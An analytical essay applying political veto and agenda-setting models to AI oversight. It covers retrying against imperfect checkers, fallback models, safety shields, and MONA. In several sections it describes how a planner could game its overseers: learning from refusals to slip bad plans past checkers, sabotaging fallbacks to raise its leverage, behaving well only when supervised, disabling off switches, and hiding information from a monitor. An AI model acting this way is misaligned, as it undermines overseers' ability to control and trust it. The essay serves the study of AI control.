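The veto holders discussed so far knew what each plan was worth to them. Real checkers make mistakes, and each retry is another chance for a mistake to affect the outcome, even if the planner has no strategy.

Suppose a bad plan passes one check with probability f, and errors on different checks are independent. If the planner submits n bad plans, all of them fail with probability (1 − f)^n, so at least one passes with probability

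1 − (1 − f)^n.

If f is 5%, this chance is 14% over three tries, 40% over ten and 92% over fifty. To keep the overall chance at 5% over ten tries, the checker could pass only about one bad plan in 200. The checker's random errors have the same effect as random turnout in the school votes, where a board could lose several times and still win once.

Researchers met this problem when they began sampling many answers from language models to get better results. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) sampled 10,000 answers to each of a set of mathematics problems and found that, for many of them, correct answers existed but were rare. More samples help in such cases if something can recognise the right answer. Proof checkers are thorough enough to do this in mathematics. Software projects mostly rely on unit tests, which run the code on chosen inputs and can pass a faulty program or fail a correct one.

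*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) added a penalty for wrong code that passes its tests. When that penalty was four times the benefit of a correct answer, the best limit was five samples or fewer for all four models compared. Those models are now old, but the reason for the result isn't specific to them.

The sixth sample is worse than the first, even though the model does not remember its earlier failures, because repeated refusals are evidence that the task is too hard for it. Suppose half of a shop's jobs are easy, so that 80% of the agent's migrations are good, and the other half are beyond it, so that all its migrations are bad. The checker passes every good migration and 5% of the bad ones. A good migration is worth 10, and a bad one that passes is worth −40.

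A try is worth an average of 7.6 on an easy job and −2 on an impossible one, which makes the first try worth 2.8 overall. But about five in six of the jobs still open after a refusal are impossible, so a second try is worth −0.4. The shop should therefore stop after one refusal, even if retrying is free.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) puts the same point as a formula. The share of accepted answers that are wrong equals

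(1 − α)ε/ρ,

where α is the share of all answers that are correct, ε is the chance that a wrong answer passes, and ρ is the share of all answers that pass. Suppose ε is 5% and every correct answer passes. If half of all answers pass, about 5% of the accepted ones are wrong. If only one in ten passes, about 47% are. The paper also had human experts recheck accepted answers, and wrong ones made up a larger share where the model had needed more attempts. Language models acting as judges underestimated the problem.

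All these calculations assume that errors are independent, but often they are not. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests programs that language models write to check agents' work. Between 88% and 96% of the false rejections came from checkers that rejected everything on their task, good or bad. An agent gains nothing by retrying against such a checker, so r is at most the value of stopping minus any loss from retrying.

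Wrongful approvals may cluster too. If a checker misses every error on 5% of tasks and makes no mistakes on the rest, ten tries are no more dangerous than one. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) therefore measures a checker's errors and accounts for how far repeated checks agree and how far different models fail on the same tasks. It uses the results to choose the models, number of samples, number of checks and acceptance threshold together. Part of its test uses the results of 175 submissions to SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs. Choosing the best-scoring of many candidates, instead of the first that passes, raises further problems when a planner can influence the scores.

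A planner that learns from refusals can get a bad plan through more often than the independent formula implies. Feedback helps an honest planner repair its plan, but a dishonest one can use the same feedback to learn what to hide. If its chance of getting a bad plan through starts at 5% and rises by five percentage points with each refusal, it has a 56% chance of succeeding within five tries, compared with 23% if it learned nothing.

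Limiting the number of tries reduces this danger, but it can also help a strategic planner. Ali and colleagues point out that a short series of offers gives the proposer considerable commitment power, because nobody expects a better offer after the last one. If the job ends after three refusals and the owner gets nothing, the planner's third plan is a take-it-or-leave-it offer with r = 0. A low limit is safer when reaching it brings in a person, as it can in Claude Code.

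## Handing the action to a trusted model, a safe controller or a person

After rejecting a migration, the shop's owner can also hand the job to an older coding model, an engineer, or a simple program that puts the database into a safe state. The planner's leverage then depends on how well the substitute would do the job.

### The gap between the planner and its substitute

Suppose a trusted model finishes the checkout page after a refusal. Its page is worse than the planner's would be and is worth 6 to the owner after the model's running costs. That makes her reversion value 6. The planner's page would be worth 10, so the planner can take 4.

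A year later, a new version of the planner can build a page worth 20. If the shop still has the same trusted model, refusing is still worth 6, and the planner can take 14. The owner keeps 6 in both years, so the whole improvement goes to the planner. If b is the value of the planner's best job and r is the value of refusing, the planner's leverage is b − r, the gap in capability between the planner and the substitute.

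| Value of the planner's best job | Value of the substitute's job | Most the planner can take | What the owner keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 20 | 6 | 14 | 6 |
| 20 | 12 | 8 | 12 |
| 20 | 19 | 1 | 19 |

If both models become twice as good, the owner keeps twice as much, but the planner can also take twice as much.

Improving the trusted model helps the owner even if the model never does a job. When the value of its work to her rises from 6 to 7, the planner has to leave her 7 to get a plan approved. A manager who looked only at usage records would see an unused model that costs money to maintain and might cancel it, and the planner could then take everything.

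In this worst case, the owner would do just as well using the trusted model alone. She gains from having the planner only if it takes less than it could, for example because it is honest or underestimates the trusted model. Having the trusted model as a substitute limits how badly things can go if the planner is as selfish as the setter model assumes.

The substitute's mistakes also reduce what the owner gets. If a model produces a page worth 8 three times out of four and a worthless page otherwise, the owner gets 6 on average. If each failure also does damage that takes away another 4, the average falls to 5.

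A weaker model may be able to supply a good substitute for one action even if it could not do the whole job. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested this in a simulated back office of an online retailer, where agents issue refunds, cancel orders and correct the inventory. A supervisor model sees each irreversible action before it happens and may replace one per run. The agent then continues on its own. Canale and Soulis also restored the moment before the replacement, let the agent take its original action, and compared how often the agent succeeded in each case.

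The best supervisor, Gemini 3.8 Flash, raised the success rate by 45.5 percentage points on 62 runs that were heading for failure. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small open-weight model, raised it by 43.5 points, and GPT-6.1 Sol by only 30.6. When GPT-6.1 Sol stepped in, it mostly made the agent read another document or order, which left the decision to the same agent, which could repeat its mistake.

The agents in this experiment were small models making unintentional errors. The supervisor, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, was also one of these agents, so it was correcting models about as capable as itself. A planner much more capable than its substitute would be harder to correct, and one with its own aims might undo the correction at its next step.

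### When a person takes over

Many designs hand a rejected action to a person. Suppose an engineer would build a page worth 9 to the owner. Her time costs 2, and the shop loses 1 in sales while it waits, so refusing is worth 6, as it was with the trusted model. In the week before Christmas, the same wait might cost 5 in sales. Refusing is then worth only 2, so the planner can take 8, although neither the planner nor the engineer has changed.

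The engineer's skill may also decline. If the agent has written every migration for a year, she may no longer know the database well, and her page might be worth 7 instead of 9. The reversion value on an ordinary day would then fall from 6 to 4.

Under the setter model, this could get steadily worse. A planner that knows the owner's limit never submits a plan the owner would refuse, so the engineer never gets any practice. As the engineer's skill declines, the planner can ask for more without causing a refusal. A stored model does not get worse from disuse.

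A person also has to be available. OpenAI advises developers whose agents can take sensitive cybersecurity actions to pause ambiguous or high-risk changes for human approval. When nobody can review a change, the system should "fail closed", meaning the action does not run. Stopping is therefore a second default, used when there is no reviewer. If the shop's engineer answers only half the time and stopping is worth nothing, refusing is worth 3 on average instead of 6.

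### A simple controller that engineers can verify

Engineers used substitutes this way long before language models existed. In the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complex, high-performance controller normally runs a machine while a much simpler controller stands by. The simple controller performs worse, but engineers can verify what it will do. A third component monitors the machine and switches to the simple controller before the machine reaches a state from which that controller could not recover.

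The switch has to come early enough, and *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes one way to find the last safe moment. Its example is a delivery drone flying between buildings in gusty wind. The designers divide a map into cells and mark those where the drone would hit a building. They then mark every cell from which the wind could push the drone into a marked cell, whatever the drone did. They repeat this until there are no more cells to mark. From any unmarked cell, the drone has at least one move that is sure to keep it in the unmarked cells. A program called a shield allows all such moves and blocks the rest.

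This treats an unlikely gust as certain, which may leave the drone with nowhere to fly. Designers can instead allow a move if the chance of a crash within a set number of steps stays below a limit. They also need a fallback, such as braking or landing, for a drone that ends up outside the safe region anyway.

A safe controller can be very reliable and still do little to reduce the planner's leverage. Landing the drone prevents damage but leaves the package undelivered, so the planner can still take the full value of the delivery. To reduce that leverage, the operator needs a substitute that can make the delivery.

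### Sending flagged requests to another model

Anthropic now uses substitution in its main products. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, automated classifiers check every request to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. If they flag a request about biology, a less capable model, Claude Opus 5, answers it. Flagged requests about offensive cybersecurity, such as building malware, go to the older Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice, and Opus handles the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back.

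The classifier holds the veto here, but the party Anthropic mainly distrusts is the user, who proposes the request. Users can change the default by turning off automatic switching. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and they can reword the request or send it to a weaker model themselves. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes a different default for developers who build software on these models, in which the request ends in a refusal unless the developer has arranged for another model to take it.

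The substitute may also refuse. Testing software from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lets users list up to three fallback models, which it tries in order. If they all decline, the user gets the refusal, so the final default is to stop.

A good substitute makes it easier to be strict, because false alarms do less harm. Suppose an answer from Fable is worth 10 to a harmless user, an answer from Opus is worth 8 and a refusal is worth nothing. The user then loses 10 from a false alarm if the conversation ends, but only 2 if Opus takes over. Anthropic can therefore allow five times as many false alarms for the same total loss to harmless users, which lets it block requests that are much less likely to be dangerous.

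Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a similar decision. The company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because harmless and dangerous work can look alike. Researchers who make live vaccines, for instance, have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. In August 2026, Anthropic narrowed the classifier, which reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests.

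Anthropic has also improved the substitute model. At Fable 5's launch, it named Opus 4.8 to answer flagged queries, and biology requests now go to the newer Opus 5. But Anthropic still doesn't consider Fable usable for professional biology research or drug development, because so much of that work goes to Opus 5. A false alarm is a much bigger problem for these users than for someone asking about a blood test.

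The shop owner wants a trusted model as good as the planner, whereas Anthropic chose Opus 5 partly because it gives less help to someone developing a biological weapon. An ideal substitute would be good at the legitimate job and bad at the harmful one, which is hard to arrange when both need the same skill.

When a request about cybersecurity or biology needs extra safety checks, OpenAI lets the user wait or switch to a faster model. It tells the user that the checks can take time and that the faster model may be less capable of handling complex requests.

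These systems deal with dangerous subjects. They would probably not protect the shop's owner from a coding agent that used too much of her computing budget, because the request to build a checkout page would look harmless.

### Replacement, projection and masking

Research on safe reinforcement learning has compared several kinds of substitute. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives rewards and gradually learns which actions pay. Some of these trials can be dangerous, so designers put a safety check between the agent and the world. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, sort such designs by what they do about actions that the check cannot verify as safe:

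- *Replacement* swaps the action for a safe one that need not resemble it. The new action may be a random choice from the safe ones or come from a failsafe controller.
- *Projection* swaps it for the nearest safe action.
- *Masking* removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses.

Suppose a car can steer up to 30 degrees left or right, but only angles up to 10 degrees are safe at its current speed. The table shows what the car does when the agent chooses an unsafe angle of 24 degrees to the right or a safe angle of 6 degrees.

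| Method | Agent chooses 24 degrees | Agent chooses 6 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement by a controller that steers straight ahead | 0 | 6 |
| Projection | 10 | 6 |
| Masking by shrinking the whole range | 8 | 2 |

The masking in the table follows a formula that Krasowski and colleagues propose for continuous actions. It shrinks every action proportionally, so it also changes those that were already safe. When the agent picks from a list, masking only has to remove the unsafe items.

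The choice of method matters more when the planner is selfish. If a rejection hands the whole job to the trusted model, a planner that is unsure of the owner's limit may play it safe by asking for less than she would accept, as the library could with its council.

Projection removes this advantage. If the system trims every excessive plan to the nearest one the owner would accept, the planner can ask for all 10 and still get her exact limit without knowing what she wants. Masking has a similar effect because it shows the planner the limit in advance.

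Under projection and masking, how much the planner gets depends on where the designers set the boundary, which can be below the most the owner would accept. If they set it at 1 and keep it there, the planner gets 1 and the owner keeps 9.

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three methods on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and keeping a four-rotor drone steady. They trained each of five learning algorithms ten times. The algorithms broke the safety rules during training when they had no protection, but never did so under any of the three methods.

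In the aircraft task, the harder of the two, replacement had the highest average reward and needed far fewer interventions than projection. Projection often left the aircraft at the edge of its safe region, where few safe actions remained for the next step. Small numerical errors also sometimes made it impossible to compute the nearest safe action. Krasowski and colleagues advised against projection unless a designer already had a suitable formula for it.

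The benchmark was early, and both tasks were small. They also reward an agent for staying close to a stable position, which is what safety requires. The results therefore provide little evidence about a planner that gains by going beyond the limits.

### What an agent learns from projection

An agent can also learn from having its actions changed. Krasowski and colleagues found that subtracting a penalty from the reward after every intervention improved both replacement and projection. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2026) explain why projection in particular needs such a penalty.

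In the steering example, the car turns 10 degrees whether the agent chooses 12, 24 or 30, and the reward is the same each time. Markgraf and colleagues call this *action aliasing*. It hinders the many algorithms that learn by estimating whether a slightly different action would have earned more. Suppose the best angle is 5 degrees and the agent chooses 24. Choosing 23 would earn the same reward, so the agent gets no evidence that it should steer less.

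Designers can add projection in two ways, and aliasing affects them differently. The first is to treat projection as part of the environment, so that when the agent sends an angle of 24, the world behaves as if it had sent 10. The agent then relies on a learned estimate, q(u), of the value of choosing angle u. Every angle above 10 has the same true value as 10, so an accurate estimate is flat there and doesn't show the agent which way to adjust the angle.

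The other way is to make projection the last step of the agent's own policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. If Φ(u) is the nearest safe angle to u, the effect of a small change in u is

q′(Φ(u)) × Φ′(u).

The first factor may correctly indicate that a smaller angle would be better. But Φ(u) is 10 for every u between 10 and 30, so Φ′(u) and the product are both zero.

This zero is exact, whereas the agent's estimate usually contains errors when projection is part of the environment. Those errors can give the flat part a slope, which sometimes gets the agent learning again. In tests with TD3, an algorithm whose policies always choose the same action in the same situation, the environment version did much better on three of four tasks. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the two versions learn in exactly the same way for some algorithms whose policies choose at random, including A2C.

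A penalty that grows with the distance to the nearest safe action restores the missing direction. If the penalty is the square of that distance, it is 196 for choosing 24 degrees and 169 for choosing 23, so steering less reduces it. For projection inside the policy, Markgraf and colleagues train a second estimate that predicts future penalties. They also test a simpler correction that uses only the current action. On every task, at least one of these two remedies made TD3 do at least as well as the environment version with penalties.

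Penalties also change what the agent is trying to achieve. In one task, the agent had to find the shortest route around obstacles, and the best safe route passed close to them. Penalties slightly reduced A2C's performance on this task.

Without a penalty, an agent may keep choosing 24 degrees throughout training. The car is safe while the projection is running, but if its developers later remove the projection because the car has never had an accident, the car will steer 24 degrees.

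### Agents that ignore overrides

Penalties work well for a pendulum because the only way to avoid an intervention is to behave safely. A more capable agent may have other ways to avoid one. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, mention an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to fool the filter that was supposed to block its dangerous actions. They ask which learning algorithms give an agent a reason to do this.

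In the standard theory of reinforcement learning, the agent's chosen action is always carried out. In Langlois and Everitt's model, the agent's policy π only proposes an action in state s, and a function P_A(a | π, s) gives the probability that action a is carried out. The function can represent a supervisor's override or the effect of a damaged robot arm.

Three of the algorithms they study keep a table of estimates, Q(s, a), of how much reward will follow if action a happens in state s. After each step, the algorithm sees the reward R and the new state s′, and moves its estimate towards a target:

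- Q-learning uses R + γ × the highest Q(s′, a′) for any next action a′.
- Virtual Sarsa uses R + γ × Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that the policy would choose next.
- Empirical Sarsa uses the same formula, but a′ is the action that actually happens next, after any override.

The number γ, which is below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Q-learning's target assumes that the agent will be free to take the best next action, even if a supervisor blocks that action every time. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning therefore eventually learns the policy that would be best without a supervisor, provided it keeps trying every action in every state. Virtual Sarsa does the same. Empirical Sarsa accounts for later overrides but not for an override of its current action, so it may avoid places where a supervisor is watching. Evolution strategies try out whole policies and favour those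 that get the most reward, so they adapt to overrides in every way that increases it.

Langlois and Everitt tested this in a small artificial world. The agent can do a task in a simulation or in reality. In either, it can do so honestly or exploit a flaw in the scoring. Honest work earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting the flaw earns one more in each. When the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If it would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3.

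| Algorithm | Where the agent chooses to work | What it does in the simulation | What happens there | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits the flaw | The supervisor aborts the task | −3 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits the flaw | Nobody intervenes | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Works honestly | The agent exploits the flaw unnoticed | 3 |

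Each algorithm learned the same behaviour in all 100 training runs. Evolution strategies produced an agent that behaves well in the simulation so that it can cheat in reality. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably the best of the four because their failures make the flaw in the scoring obvious to the supervisor, even though these two algorithms earn the least reward.

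The shop's owner has a similar reason to prefer a planner that ignores overrides. If a selfish planner asks for all 10 every time, she refuses every time and gets a page worth 6 from the trusted model. If the planner learns from her refusals, it ends up asking for 4, and she accepts and still gets 6, but its requests no longer show her how much it would take if she let it. She does have to pay to run the planner that ignores her refusals.

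Whether Q-learning ignores overrides depends on which action developers record during training. In Langlois and Everitt's version, the algorithm credits each reward to the action that was carried out, so it ignores overrides. If developers instead record the action the agent proposed, Q-learning treats the override as an ordinary consequence of that proposal and adapts to it.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* also recommends crediting the action the shield chose, because otherwise the agent may attribute the reward to the wrong action. In Krasowski and colleagues' benchmark, however, this helped with projection but reduced performance with replacement, and the best results came from recording the proposed action with a penalty. Developers who use replacement may therefore have to accept worse performance if they want an agent that doesn't learn to avoid its supervisor.

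A language model probably could not ignore overrides in the same way. Developers usually train these models with policy-gradient methods, which make a proposal more likely if a high reward followed it. Langlois and Everitt did not test such methods, but a model trained this way could learn which proposals lead to a substitution. An agent such as Codex can also read a refusal notice and change its approach in the same session, without further training.

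Ignoring overrides also has a drawback. In another small world, an agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves become random and it struggles to reach its goal. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drink the whisky because they ignore the random moves, just as they ignore a supervisor's overrides. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoid it.

The results reverse when a supervisor may interrupt the agent on its way to the goal unless the agent first disables its off switch. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa leave the switch alone, while Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disable it. None of the four algorithms behaves well in both worlds, but Langlois and Everitt suggest that Q-learning could if its designers recorded the whisky's effects as a change in the world and the supervisor's interruptions as overrides. The designers would have to decide in advance which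 kinds of interference the agent should learn to avoid.

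## Early steps that change what a later rejection leads to

In the setter model, the default is fixed, but an agent that works in several steps can change it, because every approved step changes the situation in which the next rejection happens.

### Taking the old page offline

Suppose the shop's old checkout page still works, so stopping leaves the owner no worse off and r = 0. The new page would be worth 10 to her. The agent splits the job into two steps, first taking the old page offline to convert the tables behind it and then installing the new page. If she rejects the second step, the shop can't take orders until someone restores the old page, which leaves her 4 worse off. The reversion value is now −4, and the agent can take 14 if it has access to something beyond the value of the job.

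A checker that judges each step alone may well approve the first one, because an hour without a checkout page at three in the morning loses hardly any sales. At the second step, it also approves a plan that takes 14, because that leaves the owner with −4, which is no worse than refusing.

An owner who looks ahead refuses the first step and stays at 0. The agent also gets nothing, even though a plan that split the 10 between them would have left both better off.

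| What happens | Agent gets | Owner gets |
|---|---|---|
| The owner judges each step alone | 14 | −4 |
| The owner looks ahead and refuses the first step | 0 | 0 |
| The agent binds itself in advance to take 5 | 5 | 5 |

Economists call this a hold-up problem. A parts maker that builds a factory beside its only customer runs the same risk, because the customer can demand a lower price once the factory exists. A parts maker that expects this won't build the factory. The agent in the shop would gain by promising to take only 5, but unless something enforces the promise, it can still ask for 14 after the first step.

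The owner might go ahead if she thinks the agent is likely enough to be honest. Suppose an honest agent would take 2 and leave her with 8, while a selfish one would leave her with −4. Starting is worthwhile if the agent has at least a one-third chance of being honest. If losing the old page meant a loss of 16 instead of 4, a selfish agent would leave her with −16, and the chance would have to be at least two thirds.

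The damage can also build up over small steps. If ten steps each lower the reversion value by 0.4, a checker that tolerates any loss below 0.5 per step will approve all ten, for a total loss of 4.

The agent could not get this far just by repeating a proposal. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (2026) proves that a party who gets more from a veto than from going along has no reason to go along forever, whatever the others do.

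### When today's agreement becomes tomorrow's default

A proposer that expects a different veto holder later may prefer to leave a bad default in place. *Dynamics of Policymaking* (Buisseret and Bernhardt 2017) extends the setter model to two dates. The policy the two sides agree on at the first date becomes the default at the second, and an election in between may replace either side.

The town library wants a budget 10% above the present level. This year's council would prefer a 2% increase, and next year's will prefer 5%. If the library asks for as much as it can get this year, it gets 4%. A rejection next year would then leave the budget at 4% above the present level, and next year's council will accept no more than 6%. If the library asks for nothing this year, a rejection next year would leave the budget at the present level, and that council will accept the full 10%. Waiting is better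 for the library if next year's budget will stay in force longer than this year's.

Buisseret and Bernhardt give an example from 1969, when a British Labour government tried to weaken the House of Lords. Some of the opposition came from members of its own party who wanted to abolish the chamber and feared that a reformed one would last longer.

Looking ahead can also make a veto holder more lenient. Suppose this year's council foresees the jump to 10% and cares equally about both years. If it refuses any rise now, the budget will miss its ideal by two points this year and eight next year. If it accepts 7% now, the budget will stay at 7%, because next year's council won't go higher and the library won't propose a cut. The budget will then miss the ideal by five points each year, for the same total of ten. The council will therefore accept up to 7%, whereas a short-sighted one would stop at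 4%. Buisseret and Bernhardt find that a far-sighted veto holder may accept some proposals that a short-sighted one would reject, and may reject others that a short-sighted one would accept.

### Neglect and sabotage

Sometimes a planner can lower the reversion value just by waiting. Callander and Martin (2025), in *Policy Decay and Political Competition*, study policies that fit the world less well as technology and society change. Legislators could repair such a policy, but the majority party can use the need for action to ask for more than a repair.

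Software decays in a similar way because security certificates expire and old components stop receiving fixes. If the shop's old page loses 1 in value every month, an agent that delays its proposal for four months can take 14 instead of 10, and the checker has no proposal to reject during the delay. In Romer and Rosenthal's bridge example, the highway department could get a similar result by skipping repairs.

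Research on deliberate damage in politics mostly concerns opposition parties, which don't control the agenda. Hirsch and Kastellec, in *A theory of policy sabotage*, analyse when an opposition can gain votes by blocking a policy's implementation, even if rational voters can see it doing so. In *Dynamic Policy Sabotage*, Gieczewski and Li (2020) find that the opposition puts more effort into sabotaging a moderately popular policy as the election approaches. Incumbents therefore try to pass such policies early. They leave very popular ones until late in the term, and the opposition doesn't sabotage those.

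These saboteurs need voters to turn against the incumbent, but a planner only has to make the fallback worse. Even if the owner knows that the agent broke her old page, she still has to choose between its plan and having no page. Detecting the sabotage helps her if she can then get someone else to restore the page.

### Committees that vote step by step

A single owner who looks ahead can protect herself by refusing the first step, but a committee that decides by majority may be unable to do so, even if every member looks ahead.

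Suppose three checkers vote on four database designs. Design D is in place, and the agent would most like design A.

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | A | B | C | D |
| Checker 1 | D | A | B | C |
| Checker 2 | B | C | D | A |
| Checker 3 | C | D | A | B |

All three checkers prefer D to A. If the agent can hold only one vote, the best it can get is C, which checkers 2 and 3 prefer to D. But suppose it can hold three votes, each between the current design and a new proposal, and the winner becomes the default for the next vote. The agent can then propose C, B and A in turn and win each vote.

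In the last vote, the agent can move from D to C, from C to B (which checkers 1 and 2 prefer to C), or from B to A (which checkers 1 and 3 prefer to B). With two votes left, it can make two of these moves in a row. At the first of the three votes, the checkers therefore know that accepting C will lead to A and keeping D will lead to B. Checkers 1 and 3 prefer A to B, so they vote for C, even though it is the design checker 1 likes least.

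*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version of this result. The setter in its model can't commit to later proposals, and the voters foresee everything that will follow. With enough rounds, the setter still gets its favourite outcome from any starting default if the choice is "manipulable", meaning that for every outcome except the setter's favourite, there is another that both the setter and a majority prefer to it. If the choice isn't manipulable, some starting defaults will keep the setter from getting its favourite.

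With a finite list of outcomes, the setter never needs more rounds than the number of outcomes minus one. Choices along a single line, such as the size of a budget, usually fail the condition, because any move from a point between the median voter's ideal and the setter's makes one of them worse off. The condition almost always holds when outcomes differ along at least three dimensions and voters care about their distance from an ideal point. The setter can therefore gain by tying a simple question to unrelated ones, even ones already settled in its favour. The condition also holds for dividing money, where three rounds are enough under simple majority rule.

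The theorem does not give a planner this power over a single veto holder. Ali and colleagues extend their result on dividing money beyond simple majority voting, but only to rules that give no single voter a veto. The agent in the example succeeds because the majority changes from vote to vote, so the committee prefers C to D, B to C and A to B, yet prefers D to A. One person with consistent preferences can't have such a cycle. If she looks ahead, she never has to accept a result she likes less than the original default.

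Giving each of the three checkers a veto would therefore block the agent's route to A. It would also leave D in place permanently, since checker 1 ranks D first.

### When nothing is final

A setter that can always reopen an agreement may end up weaker. *Legislative Bargaining with Reconsideration* (Diermeier and Fong, 2010) gives an example in which three legislators divide $10 in whole dollars by majority vote. The first legislator makes all the proposals, and the default split is $3, $3 and $4.

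If the first approved proposal is final, the proposer keeps $7 and offers the second legislator $3 and the third nothing. The second votes yes because she gets as much as before. But if the proposer can very probably reopen the deal, the second refuses. Once the third legislator has nothing, he has no reason to object if the proposer then suggests taking all $10. The second therefore protects the third's share to protect her own. The proposer ends up with $4 and the other two with $3 each, so the proposer loses $3 by having the power to reopen the deal.

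This result differs from the agenda-control theorem because of the deadline. In both models the setter can keep changing what the committee has approved, but Ali and colleagues assume a known last round, after which the setter can't change anything. In the example of the four designs, suppose the committee starts from C. With one vote left, the agent can get B approved. If the votes could go on forever, the checkers would expect B to lead to A, and since a majority prefers C to A, they would refuse to leave C.

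Ali and colleagues show that whenever the list of outcomes is finite, a setter does at least as well with several rounds and a known end as with one round, and at least as well with one round as with no known end. They suggest that a setter may invent a crisis to create a deadline. Developers who give an agent a fixed number of steps also give it a deadline, which could matter if a group of checkers decides by majority.

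A moving default can also favour the party with the veto. *Dynamic legislative bargaining with veto power* (Nunnari, 2021) studies a committee that repeatedly divides money, with each agreement standing until the next. Eventually, the member with a veto gets almost all of the money. Unlike a checker, though, that member can sometimes set the agenda.

### Approving the whole plan

The shop's owner could avoid the hold-up problem by approving both steps together, if the controlling program then runs exactly what she approved. She would compare the finished plan with her original 0, so the agent could take at most 10. A selfish agent would still leave her with 0, but she could let a possibly honest agent start without risking a loss of 4. The agent also benefits, because she no longer has a reason to refuse the first step.

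Plans often need to change halfway, though. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the conversion fails unexpectedly and the agent has to ask for approval again while the old page is offline. The agent can then take 14, leaving her with −4. If the original plan leaves her with y, approving it is worth 0.8y − 0.8 to her, so she should insist on keeping at least 1. The agent also has a motive to write plans that are likely to need revision.

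A planner that proposes a whole plan can tie an unwanted change to a necessary one. *Veto Institutions, Hostage-Taking, and Tacit Cooperation* (Fox and Polborn, 2023) compares the veto of an American president, who must accept or reject a whole bill, with a line-item veto, which can strike out parts of it. The line-item veto stops a legislature from forcing a bad project through by attaching it to a good one, but it also breaks up bargains in which each side accepts something it dislikes to get something it wants. The owner faces the same trade-off when she decides whether to approve a migration as a whole or command by command.

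Long plans are also harder to judge. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) recommends that designers make each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. An owner who can't follow a plan of 200 commands gains little from seeing all of it in advance.

### Keeping steps reversible

A rollback undoes an approved step and restores what was there before. It goes further than a safe state, which only ensures that stopping does no more harm. If the shop can put the old page back at no cost, r stays at 0 after the first step and the agent can't take more than 10.

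If a rollback leaves the owner worse off by 1, the reversion value is −1 and the agent can take 11. A rollback that does no harm when it works but fails a quarter of the time has the same effect, because a one-in-four chance of losing 4 is also an expected loss of 1.

Preparing for a rollback takes money too. Suppose the shop must spend 0.5 in advance to keep the old page ready. By the second step that money is gone, and a selfish agent will leave the owner with only what the old page is worth. She ends up with −0.5, so the hold-up problem returns on a smaller scale. But she will now let the agent start if she thinks the chance that it is honest is at least about 6%, compared with 33% without the rollback.

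Engineers can often avoid the problem by changing the order of the steps. They build the new tables beside the old ones, copy the data, move customers across and delete the old tables last. If the owner refuses the deletion, she still has a working new page and only some wasted storage, so the agent can put very little pressure on her to approve it.

A rollback gets harder every day after the switch, because new orders may exist only in the new tables. It also can't recall a sent email or make a leaked password secret again. Designers can also forbid irreversible actions, for example by preventing an agent from fully deleting a file. Farquhar and colleagues consider this sensible, but only in settings where people know which actions are dangerous and there are few other ways to bring about the same outcome. An agent that can't delete a file may still be able to overwrite it.

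Legislators sometimes accept waste, perhaps for a similar reason. *Gridlock and Inefficient Policy Instruments* (2018) models veto players who disagree about when to start and end an intervention, with each policy staying in force until they agree to change it. Inefficiency can make a policy more appealing to them, presumably because everyone will be more willing to repeal it later. Keeping two checkout pages running is also wasteful, but it makes the first step easier to approve.

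### Training a planner not to plan across approvals

Developers can also try to remove the planner's motive for lowering the reversion value. Ordinary reinforcement learning creates this motive because it credits each action with the rewards that come later. If the shop's agent were rewarded for the value it took for itself, training would teach it to remove the old page first, since that raises its later reward from 10 to 14.

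Farquhar and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, propose a method called myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, or MONA. It changes what the agent maximises when it chooses action a in situation s:

- ordinary training: R(s, a) + expected later rewards
- MONA: R(s, a) + A(s, a)

R is the immediate reward. A is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task, which she makes without seeing what follows. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if their steps make sense to the overseer. Taking the old page offline would earn a good score only if she could see a reason for it, and the extra 4 at the next step would not count.

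MONA doesn't stop the agent from exploiting a bad default that already exists. If the old page is offline for a good reason, the agent can ask for 14 in a single action and get an immediate reward. Farquhar and colleagues say their method can't prevent one-step reward hacking, where an agent scores well in a way the designers don't want. The owner would still want a rollback for steps that have to lower the reversion value.

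The MONA paper tested the method in three settings, using the same rewards for MONA and for ordinary training. In one, a language model first wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code that had to pass them. An evaluator checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the whole problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that all had the same correct answer, so that trivial code would pass. This resembles the checkout example, because an approved first step makes the second one easier to get through. Models trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better code, as measured by separate tests they didn't control.

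In another, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. In the data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in its tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor didn't detect this. Under MONA, the model's decisions did not depend on nationality.

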